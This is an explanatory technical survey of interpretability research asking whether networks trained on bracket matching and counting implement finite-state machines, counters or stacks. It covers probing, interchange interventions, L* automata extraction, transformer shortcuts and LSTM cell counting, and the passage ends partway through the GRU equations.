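# Stacks, counters and finite-state machines as hypotheses about networks trained on bracket matching and counting

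## Formal languages, abstract machines and what it means for a network to implement one

A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. Examples are the set of all correctly nested bracket strings and the set of all strings in which a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's. Formal language theory pairs these sets with abstract machines that recognise them, which means that they accept the strings in the set and reject all others. The machines for bracket matching and counting are finite-state machines, counters and stacks, which are simple and fully described in textbooks. These tasks are useful for studying neural networks because a researcher who trains a network on bracket strings already has several exact procedures that solve the task, and can look inside the network for one of them.

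That search involves three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the architecture can implement the machine with some setting of its weights, and a mathematical construction can show that it can. The second is whether training finds such a setting, and accuracy on unseen strings is evidence about this. The third is whether a particular trained network uses the machine or reaches the same answers on the test strings in some other way, which only experiments on the network's internal activations can show.

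### The languages

Most of the research uses a handful of languages.

| Language | Members | A member | Not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | n a's, then n b's | `aaabbb` | `aabbb` |
| a^n b^n c^n | n a's, then n b's, then n c's | `aabbcc` | `aabbc` |
| Dyck-1 | correctly nested brackets of one type | `(())()` | `())(` |
| Dyck-k | correctly nested brackets of k types | `([])()` (k = 2) | `([)]` |
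| Dyck-(k, m) | Dyck-k with at most m brackets open at once | `([])` (k = 2, m = 2) | `([()])` |
| Shuffle-k | k bracket types, each balanced on its own, crossing allowed | `([)]` (k = 2) | `([)` |

The depth of a bracket string at any point is the number of opening brackets read so far minus the number of closing brackets. A string belongs to Dyck-1 exactly when its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Dyck-(k, m) because clauses in human languages nest, but rarely beyond depth three. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) brought the shuffle languages into this research. Every Dyck-2 string is also a Shuffle-2 string, but a Shuffle-2 string whose brackets cross is not a Dyck-2 string.

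### The machines

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and incoming symbol. Its only memory is the state it is in. That is enough to recognize Dyck-(2, 3), because each state can stand for one list of unclosed brackets. There is one empty list, two lists of length one, four of length two and eight of length three, so fifteen states are enough, plus one for rejected strings.

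A counter machine is a finite-state machine with one or more integer counters that it can raise, lower, reset and compare with zero. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) describe counter machines for a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n. The machine for a^n b^n raises its counter on each a and lowers it on each b. Its states track whether the b's have begun, so it rejects any string in which an a follows a b. It accepts if it ends in the state for reading b's with the counter at zero. The machine for a^n b^n c^n has a second counter, which it raises on each b and lowers on each c.

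A stack machine, or pushdown automaton, is a finite-state machine with a last-in, first-out memory. It can put a symbol on top, remove the top symbol, and inspect nothing below the top. For bracket matching it stores each opening bracket and removes it when the partner arrives, so the top of the stack is always the most recent opening bracket that has not yet been closed. Here is a stack machine reading `[([])`:

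| Symbol read | Action | Stack, bottom to top | Depth | Closing bracket that may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | add | `[` | 1 | `]` |
| `(` | add | `[ (` | 2 | `)` |
| `[` | add | `[ ( [` | 3 | `]` |
| `]` | remove | `[ (` | 2 | `)` |
| `)` | remove | `[` | 1 | `]` |

The string is a legal prefix that one more `]` would complete. Depth is the height of the stack. The stack is the same after the fifth symbol as after the first, because the closed brackets no longer matter.

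With a single bracket type, all stack entries are identical, so the stack holds no information beyond its height. Suzgun and colleagues therefore define a one-counter machine as a stack machine whose stack alphabet has one symbol. To recognise Dyck-1, the machine adds one for each `(`, subtracts one for each `)`, rejects the string if it reads a `)` when the count is zero, and accepts if the count is zero at the end.

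Two bracket types break this. The prefixes `([` and `[(` both have depth 2, but only `]` can close next in the former and only `)` in the latter. Giving each type its own counter doesn't help, because both prefixes contain one open round bracket and one open square bracket. (Separate counters do recognise Shuffle-2, where the order is irrelevant.)

A counting argument shows that a counter machine cannot recognise Dyck-2, even with more counters or a cleverer encoding. There are 2^m different sequences of m opening brackets of two types, and each needs a different sequence of closing brackets. A machine with Q states and k counters, each changing by at most one per symbol or resetting, can reach at most Q × (2m + 1)^k configurations after m symbols. With ten states and one counter, that allows at most 170 configurations after eight symbols, but there are 256 sequences to tell apart, so at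 least two must lead to the same configuration. The machine then gives both the same answer when the same closing brackets follow, although those brackets can match only one of them. For any fixed number of states and counters, 2^m exceeds the bound once m is large enough, so adding more only increases the length at which the machine must fail. Weiss and colleagues prove this for palindromes, and the proof carries over to Dyck-2 with closing brackets in place of the mirrored half.

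### Across the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy orders languages by the grammars that generate them. Regular languages, which finite-state machines recognise, are a subset of the context-free languages, which stack machines recognise, and those are a subset of the context-sensitive languages. Counter languages do not fit into this order. One counter recognises a^n b^n, which is context-free and not regular. Two counters recognise a^n b^n c^n, which is context-sensitive. A single stack cannot recognise it, because checking the b's against the a's empties the stack and leaves nothing to compare with the c's. Yet no number of counters can recognise Dyck-2, which is context-free. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) draws the counter languages and the context-free languages as overlapping regions, neither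 containing the other. A network that recognises a^n b^n c^n may therefore still be unable to recognise Dyck-2, even though Dyck-2 is lower in the hierarchy.

All this assumes that the machine takes one step per input symbol. With unlimited extra steps, two counters can compute anything a computer can.

On real hardware, a recurrent network with d units of p bits each has at most 2^(dp) configurations, so, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, it is strictly speaking a finite-state machine. Calling it a counter or a stack is therefore a claim about how its memory is organised. A counter uses the same rule to go from 1 to 2 as from 40 to 41. A finite-state machine with a separate state for each depth needs a separate transition for each step, and there is no reason to expect it to contain the right transitions for depths that never occurred in training. This is partly why length generalisation,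 meaning accuracy on strings longer than any in the training data, matters so much in this field.

### Recurrent networks and attention

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The simplest kind, the Elman or simple RNN, computes h(t) = tanh(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b), where x(t) encodes the current symbol and W, U and b are learned in training. The LSTM and the GRU, two widely used variants, add learned gates that control how much of the old state survives each step. A recurrent network can retain information about the prefix only in the vectors it carries forward, so it can be compared fairly directly with an abstract machine.

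A transformer instead computes a vector for every position in the string, layer by layer, and moves information between positions by attention. It derives a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all available positions, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted average of the values. A mask usually restricts each position to itself and earlier ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that a transformer starts its computation from scratch at each step and cannot directly maintain a counter. It has to compute the depth, or some substitute for it, from the earlier symbols, for instance by averaging over them or by attending to the matching bracket.

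### What every correct recogniser must keep apart

Two prefixes are equivalent if exactly the same continuations turn them into members of the language. In Dyck-1, `()` and `(())` are equivalent, but `(` and `((` are not, because a single `)` completes only the first. If a recogniser reading from left to right is in the same internal state after two prefixes that are not equivalent, it will accept both or reject both for any given continuation. For at least one continuation, it will therefore be wrong about one of them. So any correct recogniser must distinguish prefixes that are not equivalent. This is the central idea of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which adds that the number of equivalence classes equals the number of states in the smallest finite-state machine for the language. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite-state machine can recognise the language.

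Legal prefixes fall into one class per depth in Dyck-1, and one class per list of unclosed brackets in Dyck-2. Hewitt and colleagues derive a lower bound on memory from this. A recurrent network for Dyck-(k, m) must reach a different state after each of the k^m sequences of m opening brackets, so 2^(dp) must be at least k^m, whatever computation the network uses.

If a recurrent network solves Dyck-1, the theorem already guarantees that its hidden state contains the current depth, though not that the depth is easy to extract. Reading the depth from the hidden state therefore doesn't show which machine the network implements. The depth could come from a counter, a finite-state machine with one state per depth, a stack whose height the researcher has picked up, or two running tallies of opening and closing brackets. In a transformer, the guarantee is weaker at any one position, because later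 positions can attend to the earlier symbols. The vectors for the whole prefix must jointly contain the information, but no single vector has to contain all of it.

The argument also applies only to networks that are exactly right, and a network can be very accurate without distinguishing states that it should. In Dyck-2, the prefixes `((` and `[(` allow the same next symbols, and the shortest continuation that distinguishes them is two symbols long: `))` can follow `((` but not `[(`. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, construct an extreme case from a version of Connect-4 in which play continues until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the position and rates all seven columns as equally likely predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states. They also trained transformers on taxi routes through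 Manhattan. The predicted turns were almost always valid, and the internal states appeared to encode the taxi's location, but the street map they reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained streets that could not physically exist.

### What a mechanism hypothesis adds

Besides showing that a count is present, anyone who claims that a network implements a counter has to identify the part of the network that acts as the counter, specify how its activations translate to integers, and predict what happens when someone changes those activations.

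Philosophers reached a similar point by another road. An early proposal was that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states makes the transitions line up. Critics replied with "triviality arguments": such mappings come too cheaply. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer with causal abstraction, which demands that interventions line up as well. Write L for the network, H for the machine, τ for the translation from network states to machine states, and ω for the matching translation of interventions. The condition is

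τ(Run(L after intervention i)) = Run(H after intervention ω(i)).

Changing the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the machine and running it.

Suppose a recurrent network for Dyck-1 has one unit that always equals a tenth of the depth, so the translation from the unit's value to the machine's depth is "multiply by ten". After `((`, the unit is at 0.2. If an experimenter overwrites it with 0.1, the machine's depth drops from 2 to 1, and under the hypothesis the network should treat the string as complete after a single `)`. If the network's behaviour doesn't change, the unit merely tracks depth and the network computes its answers elsewhere.

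Researchers have several tools for testing such hypotheses, and they differ in how much they can establish.

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A probe for bracket depth should output 2 after `((` and 1 after `(()`. A probe can find information in the activations but cannot show that later computation depends on it, because probing doesn't change the network.

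Ablation removes a direction, a component or an attention link to see what the network can no longer do. For example, an experimenter who suspects that one unit in a network trained on Shuffle-2 counts square brackets might hold that unit at zero. If the suspicion is correct, the network should make mistakes on `]` but still handle `)` correctly.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to find where a piece of information takes effect. A transformer trained on Dyck-2 should predict `]` as the next closing bracket after `([()` and `)` after `((()`. The two prefixes differ only in their second symbol, so an experimenter can copy the activations at that position from one run to the other, one layer at a time. The prediction should flip in layers before the information reaches the last position, but not in later layers.

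An interchange intervention is the same operation with a stricter test. The experimenter runs a base input, sets some part of the network to the value it takes on a source input, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Suppose the base is `(` and the source is `(((`. After the network reads the base, the experimenter sets the suspected depth unit to its value after the source, and the network then reads a `)`. Normally the depth would be 0 and another `)` would be illegal. With the swap, the machine's depth is 2, so the network should treat another `)` as legal and the string as unfinished. The substituted value is one the network produces on a real input, which is an advantage over setting a unit to an arbitrary number.

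Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. How much this score shows depends on which swaps are included, because agreement is weak evidence when a swap changes neither output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore reports success rates only for pairs of inputs where the swap alters the output.

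A high score does not prove that a network implements an algorithm if the translation is too powerful. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. Using flexible non-linear maps, they also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random, untrained weights, for a task that requires working out which of two named people receives something. It is hard to credit such networks with the algorithm. The translation from activations to depth therefore needs to be simple, such as reading a single unit or a single direction. But restricting the translation this way assumes that networks store variables in such simple forms, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

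### What the training task demands

The phrase "trained on Dyck-2" can describe quite different tasks, and they do not require the same information.

In next-symbol-set prediction, the network reads a member of the language and, after each symbol, predicts every symbol that may come next. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) defines the target after a prefix u as every symbol a for which some continuation v makes uav a member, plus an end marker if u is already a member. The same prefix can have different targets in different languages. After `([`, the only closing bracket Dyck-2 permits is `]`, whereas Shuffle-2 permits both `]` and `)`. For Dyck-k, the target depends only on which bracket, if any, is on top of the stack. For Dyck-(k, m), it also depends on whether the depth has reached m, because no further bracket may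 open there. To predict all later targets correctly as well, a recurrent network needs the whole list of unclosed brackets.

Ordinary language modelling, in which the network assigns probabilities to the next symbol, is similar to this but gives the network less to learn from, because the training signal includes only the symbol that followed, not the other symbols that could have followed.

Other experiments test only the prediction of closing brackets. A network that must name the right type whenever the next symbol is a closing bracket needs the top of the stack but never has to detect an empty stack. An easier version removes the last symbol from a complete Dyck-2 string and asks the network to predict it. Exactly one bracket is then unclosed, and a two-state machine can identify its type without a stack or a counter. If the number of round brackets so far is odd, the answer is `)`, and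 otherwise it is `]`. Suzgun and colleagues found that an LSTM with four hidden units learned this version perfectly within a few passes through the data. On next-symbol-set prediction for Dyck-2, their best LSTM of the same size got every prediction right in only 48.24% of unseen strings of the training lengths, and in 1.46% of longer ones. Perfect accuracy on the final bracket is therefore very weak evidence that a network implements a stack.

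Classifying whole strings matches the theory, because formal results about machines concern recognisers. The network outputs one label at the end of each string, so training provides only a single bit of feedback per string. Training also requires non-members, and much depends on how the experimenter makes them. A random string of brackets usually contains an error that a crude check would catch. Butoi and colleagues therefore made about half of their candidate non-members by taking members and inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. On Dyck-(2, 3) the best simple RNN reached 100% accuracy, the best LSTM 98% and the best transformer 82%. The transformer did worst on non-members only one or two edits away from a member. Earlier work had explicitly constructed transformers that recognise bounded Dyck languages,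 so the shortfall reflects what training found rather than a limit on what the architecture can express. The result covers only small networks, with five layers and about 64,000 parameters, and one way of encoding position.

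## Finite-state machines as descriptions of trained networks

A recurrent network on real hardware is a finite-state machine because it has finitely many hidden states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) proves this by giving the machine one state for each possible hidden state and copying the transitions from the network's update rule. With 50 units of 32 bits, the machine can have 2^1600 states. The same construction gives an equally large machine for an untrained network, so the machine's existence is no evidence about what the network has learned.

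They also prove the converse, that a simple recurrent network can implement any finite-state machine. Their construction has one hidden unit for each pair of a symbol and a state. Exactly one unit is on at a time, and its label gives the machine's current state. The next symbol sends a 1 to every unit labelled with that symbol. The active unit sends a 1 to every unit whose label is a correct next step from the current state. A bias subtracts 1 from each total, so only the unit that received both signals turns on. A machine for parity, which tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, has two states and two symbols, so four units are enough.

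Two strings that lead to the same machine state usually produce slightly different hidden vectors in a trained network. A useful hypothesis therefore assigns each state of a small machine one or more regions of the network's state space. For the hypothesis to hold, each possible next symbol must move all the vectors for one machine state into regions for the same next state, and the network must give the same output for all of them. Differences between vectors for the same state then never affect the network's output.

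### Clustering hidden states

In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) noticed that the hidden vectors of a well-trained network fall into clusters, and guessed that the clusters were the states of a finite-state machine that the network had learned. Their method for recovering the machine has four steps.

1. Divide the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space into q^N boxes.
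2. Start from the network's initial hidden state and feed in each symbol of the alphabet. Every box reached for the first time becomes a new machine state, and every step becomes a transition.
3. Continue from each new box, letting the first hidden vector that landed there stand for the whole box, until no step leads to a new one. A state accepts if the network's output unit is above 0.5.
4. Merge equivalent states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

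In the worked example, a network with two hidden units accepts strings that do not contain three 0s in a row. Dividing each unit's range into q = 3 intervals gives nine boxes, and the search reaches six of them. The smallest machine for this language has four states, so some of the six are duplicates.

The third step is risky because other vectors in the same box may behave differently from the first. Different values of q can also produce different machines from the same network. Omlin and Giles recommend the smallest machine that classifies the whole training set correctly. They tested this on networks with eight hidden units that had learned a random ten-state language from 1,000 strings. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks misclassified 4.59% on average, and the smallest consistent machines only 0.02%. These machines are excellent for recovering the language, but they are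 idealised versions of the networks. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' extra errors to internal states that become unstable over long strings, and the extracted machines omit this instability.

The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of units. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the method with q = 2 on networks whose state spaces had at least 2^50 boxes. The method did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines it had built by then often had more than 60,000 states.

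*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a clustering method that doesn't require choosing a grid in advance. The method links all hidden states within a distance ε of each other, treats each connected group as one state, and merges groups until every symbol has a single outcome in each state. If the merging produces a contradiction, it halves ε and starts again. Transitions that never occurred in the sample remain undefined.

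### Querying the network with L*

L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a finite-state machine from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, returns a string that the machine misclassifies. Weiss and colleagues used the trained network to answer both kinds of query.

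L* records the answers to its membership queries in a table with prefixes as rows and possible continuations as columns. If a network has learned Dyck-1, an early table might look like this:

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by `)` |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| `(` | reject | accept |
| `((` | reject | reject |
| `)` | reject | reject |

Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state, which is the Myhill–Nerode idea applied to a finite sample of continuations. This table has three different rows, so L* proposes a machine with three states. The machine accepts brackets nested one deep and treats `((`, like `)`, as a prefix that no continuation can make valid. The string `(())` is a counterexample, because the network accepts it and the machine does not. L* then adds the continuation `))` as a column, which separates `((` from `)`, and the next machine handles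 nesting to depth 2.

The network answers a membership query by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can compare a machine and a network on every string. Weiss and colleagues approximate the comparison with a second, cruder machine whose states are regions of the network's hidden space, starting with a single region. The algorithm explores both machines in parallel, starting with the shortest strings, and checks for two kinds of conflict.

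If the network and the proposed machine classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. The other conflict arises when two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed machine. The machine must accept some continuation from one of those states and reject it from the other, so the algorithm appends that continuation to both strings and runs the extended strings through the network. If the network classifies either one differently from the proposed machine, that extended string is a counterexample. If the classifications match on both, the region is too coarse, and a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between sets of points, splits it in two.

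Every counterexample found this way is a string on which the machine and the network really disagree, and the final machine has separate states only where the network treated actual strings differently. The machine and the network may still disagree on other strings. The method recovered the target language exactly for 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages with five or ten states, with a limit of 30 seconds for each extraction.

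### What L* extracted from bracket networks

Weiss and colleagues then trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, on balanced parentheses with lower-case letters scattered among them. Both networks correctly classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings, which included balanced strings up to depth 11.

L* produced a series of machines for balanced parentheses up to some maximum depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Within 400 seconds it reached depth 8 for both the GRU and the LSTM, and the final machines agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, L* reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM. Clustering with k-means, which sorts hidden states into a preset number of groups, did little better even with 100 groups. Its best machines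 roughly recognized balanced parentheses up to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

No finite-state machine recognises brackets nested to every depth, so with a perfect network the series of extracted machines would never end. A counter would produce such a series, but so would a network with a separate region for each depth up to eight or more. L* cannot distinguish the two, because it matches the machine only to the network's accept and reject decisions and uses the hidden states only to find counterexamples faster. Two networks that behave identically could therefore yield the same machine even if their mechanisms differ.

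The counterexamples revealed more about the GRU. The second-to-last was an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted despite its perfect score on the training set. The next machine no longer matched balanced parentheses up to any depth. Random sampling never found such a string. Weiss and colleagues report that this happened often. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign.

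### Composing transitions in parallel

A transformer has no hidden state that passes from one symbol to the next, and it usually has far fewer layers than the string has symbols. It can still reproduce a machine's output, because the effects of symbols can be combined before the starting state is known. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, treat each symbol as a function from states to states. In the parity machine, a 1 flips the state and a 0 keeps it. Two neighbouring functions combine into one, and the order in which neighbours are grouped makes no difference to the result. For the string `10110010`, the computation takes three rounds instead of eight steps:

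| Stage | Block size | Effect of each block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, keep, flip, keep |
| Layer 1 | 2 | flip, keep, keep, flip |
| Layer 2 | 4 | flip, flip |
| Layer 3 | 8 | keep |

The overall effect is "keep", so the number of 1s is even. Each position combines its own block with the block that ends just before it, so that every position gets an answer. The final position covers two symbols after the first layer, four after the second and all eight after the third. For a larger machine, a block's summary lists the final state for each possible starting state.

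Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate any finite-state machine in this way, using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the string's length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an explicit construction with one attention head per layer, in which r + 2 layers handle strings of up to 2^r − 1 symbols. Six layers are therefore enough for 15 symbols, and twelve are enough for 1,023.

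Parity has an even shallower shortcut. A single attention layer can count the 1s by weighting all positions equally, and its feed-forward part then maps the count, four in the example, to "even". Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers is enough for each "solvable" machine, roughly one that can be built from modular counters and resettable memory cells. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is not solvable in this sense, and a fixed number of layers cannot do it for all lengths unless TC0 and NC1, two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different, are the same.

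To test whether transformers learn shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using strings of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. In a related experiment on Dyck-(4, 8), which is a finite-state language because its stack is bounded, transformers learned to identify the top of the stack with 100% accuracy.

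The parity networks made the errors one would expect if they were counting 1s. Their accuracy fell when the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from the 50% used in training, and it was lowest on strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training. A feed-forward layer that learns separately whether each count is even or odd can't be expected to classify a count correctly after few examples of it. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings for both parity and bracket matching, while LSTMs stayed perfect. Liu and colleagues did not trace the mechanism inside the parity networks, so counting remains an inference from the pattern of errors.

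### Extracting machines from transformers

Since L* needs only answers about strings, it also works on a network without a running state. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then applies L* to the imitation. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting states describe the imitation and may have nothing to do with the transformer. They query the transformer directly and use its activations just before the output layer as the state space. The transformer computes these activations from the whole prefix at once, so they can correspond to the machine's current state even though the network never performs the individual transitions.

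Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For single-type brackets with a maximum depth of 1 or 2, L* recovered the exact target machine in all three runs. At maximum depth 2, however, the transformers made their first mistake after about 45 symbols on average. The extracted machine makes no mistakes at any length, so here too it describes ideal behavior that the network only approximates. On parity, the transformers did no better than chance near the end of the test strings, and extraction also failed.

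They also found that transformers trained only on valid strings do not learn the state a machine enters after an illegal symbol. A transformer that has learned the wrong language can therefore get a perfect score on an evaluation that checks only valid strings.

### Inside transformers that track state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the parallel composition itself. They fine-tuned language models, mainly the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, to follow three or five objects through sequences of 100 rearrangements and to give the current order after each one. They compared four candidate algorithms:

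- a sequential one that adds one rearrangement per layer;
- a parallel one that finishes in a fixed number of layers;
- an associative one that combines ever larger blocks, as in the parity table;
- a parity-associative one that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, and then finds the rest of the answer by combining blocks.

Li and colleagues' main test was a form of activation patching. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then restored the original activations for the first t positions at one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. Under the associative algorithm, information about the first rearrangement travels twice as far with each layer, so the number of positions that must be restored should double with each layer, whereas under the sequential algorithm that number should grow by one.

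Some models showed the doubling pattern. Others showed the pattern for the parity-associative algorithm, in which restoring a shorter prefix brought back part of the answer but not its parity. Probes agreed with the patching results in every case, and no model showed signs of the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm. Li and colleagues caution that the algorithms require these patterns, but a different mechanism could produce them too. The results do rule out step-by-step simulation in these models, which "the transformer implements a finite-state machine" would suggest if read literally.

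The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, while Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they were pre-trained and the parity-associative one if they were not. Training on parity first pushed models towards the parity-associative algorithm, which generally worked less well on longer sequences. With either algorithm, accuracy was near perfect up to roughly the length of the training sequences and then collapsed.

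Smaller transformers trained from scratch may not track the full state. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer transformers on the 12 rearrangements of four objects that an even number of swaps can produce. These fall into three classes of four, and the class of the final result does not depend on the order of the inputs. From position 17 onwards, one such transformer predicted the right class 99.96% of the time and the right state 24.98% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing among the four members of the class. In tests on several such tasks, shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed the predictions. A three-state machine describes this network's later predictions well, but the 12-state machine it was trained to simulate does not.

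Some ways of grouping states into classes let a network update the class one symbol at a time but not combine the classes of two blocks. The recurrent networks in the same study, LSTMs and GRUs, passed through such groupings during training, and some went on to track the exact state. Zhang and Li found no such grouping in their standard transformers, as one would expect if those networks combine blocks or ignore order.

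In one GRU that tracked 60 states, Zhang and Li found 20 classes of three states each. The average hidden vectors of these classes formed the corners of an approximate dodecahedron in a three-dimensional subspace. They swapped that part of the hidden state between two runs, then gave both runs the same further inputs. The later predictions followed the class swapped in. This is much stronger evidence than a machine extracted by L*, because L* extraction doesn't change the network's activations.

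### Writing the state down

A transformer can acquire a running state by writing each intermediate state into its output and reading it back, a technique known as chain of thought. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained transformers to do this on three tasks with 60 states each. Activation patching showed that the feed-forward layers, especially the last one, contributed most to tracking the state. The researchers could assign 90% of the neurons in that last layer to a particular next state. Prompts activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones otherwise.

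Replacing the most recent written state with a wrong one reduced accuracy on the next state to 1.7%, whereas errors in earlier written states made almost no difference. The transformer evidently computes the next state from the last state and the current input, as a finite-state machine does. But the procedure did not extend to longer inputs. After training on sequences of up to 20 inputs, accuracy was 99% at length 20, 24% at length 24 and zero at length 30, while an LSTM remained perfect throughout. A correct transition rule is not enough if the transformer cannot use attention to find the right input to apply it to.

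Work from 2026 suggests that length remains the main obstacle. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) finds that transformers trained on state tracking learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) adds recurrence to the transformer. After 256 swaps of five objects, the recurrent version gave the right final order 97.3% of the time, compared with 0.85% for an ordinary transformer, which is about chance for 120 possible orders. When the inputs were arbitrary rearrangements instead of swaps, every model stayed close to chance. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested large pre-trained models, both open ones that mix attention with recurrence and closed frontier ones, and none reliably solved long tasks based on solvable machines.

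## Counters in LSTMs and other recurrent networks

Counting is hard for a simple recurrent network because tanh confines each unit to values between −1 and 1, so a unit cannot hold an integer that keeps growing. In the 1990s, Paul Rodriguez, Janet Wiles and others trained such networks on a^n b^n and related languages, and the networks did learn to count to some extent. According to Suzgun and colleagues, most of them could not handle strings much longer than those in training.

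### Counting with bounded units

A network can keep a count within a bounded range by shrinking a value instead of adding to it. Suppose it stores a number that starts at 1, halves on each a and doubles on each b. After n a's the number is 1/2^n, and n b's then return it to 1. Each count has its own value, but the values get closer together as the count grows. The values for 10 and 11 differ by less than 0.0005, so a small disturbance can make the network confuse them.

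A unit could also count by adding a small step for each symbol. But if it computes h(t) = tanh(h(t−1) + 0.1) for each a, its value levels off near 0.61, where tanh removes as much as the step adds. A smaller step only delays the leveling off. Weiss and colleagues point out that training can produce a step small enough for the counts in the training data, but longer strings then push the unit out of the range in which it works.

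Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network also cannot keep the count as three or more binary digits, spread over several units, if it must count up on one symbol and down on another. In their proof, a positive value stands for 1 and a negative value for 0. The current symbol enters the update only as an added term, so swapping "up" for "down" changes each unit's input by a fixed amount, whatever the count. From 1 (001), "up" leads to 2 (010) and "down" to 0 (000), so "up" must give the middle digit a larger input than "down" does. From 3 (011), "up" leads to 4 (100) and "down" to 2 (010), so "up" must give the middle digit a smaller input than "down" does, which is impossible if the difference is fixed.

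### How an LSTM cell counts

The LSTM has a second vector, the cell state c, which passes from one step to the next without going through tanh. At each step the network computes three gates and a candidate value, then updates the cell state and the hidden state:

- forget gate: f(t) = σ(Wf·x(t) + Uf·h(t−1) + bf)
- input gate: i(t) = σ(Wi·x(t) + Ui·h(t−1) + bi)
- output gate: o(t) = σ(Wo·x(t) + Uo·h(t−1) + bo)
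- candidate: c̃(t) = tanh(Wc·x(t) + Uc·h(t−1) + bc)
- cell state: c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·c̃(t)
- hidden state: h(t) = o(t)·tanh(c(t))

The function σ, the sigmoid, produces values between 0 and 1, and the last two lines apply to each dimension separately. Weiss and colleagues showed that one dimension of c becomes a counter if the gates and the candidate are saturated, meaning that they sit at the ends of their ranges:

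| Operation | f | i | c̃ | New cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | c + 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

The network uses h to compare the counter with zero. With the output gate open, h is 0 at a count of 0, 0.76 at 1, 0.96 at 2 and very close to 1 from 3 upwards. This makes zero easy to distinguish from other counts, but 40 is practically indistinguishable from 41. An LSTM therefore cannot reliably compare two large counters, and it does better to track the difference between a's and b's in a single counter than to count them separately. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) describes how a saturated hidden state keeps the gates, and so the count, stable but gives the classifier little information.

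The GRU has no separate cell state:

- update gate: z(t) = σ(Wz·x(t) + Uz·h(t−1) + bz)
- reset gate: r(t) = σ(Wr·x(t) + Ur·h(t−1) + br)
- candidate: h̃(t) = tanh(Wh·x(t) + Uh·(r(t)·h(t−1)) + bh)
- hidden state: h(t) = z(t)·h(t−1) + (1 − z(t))·h̃(t)

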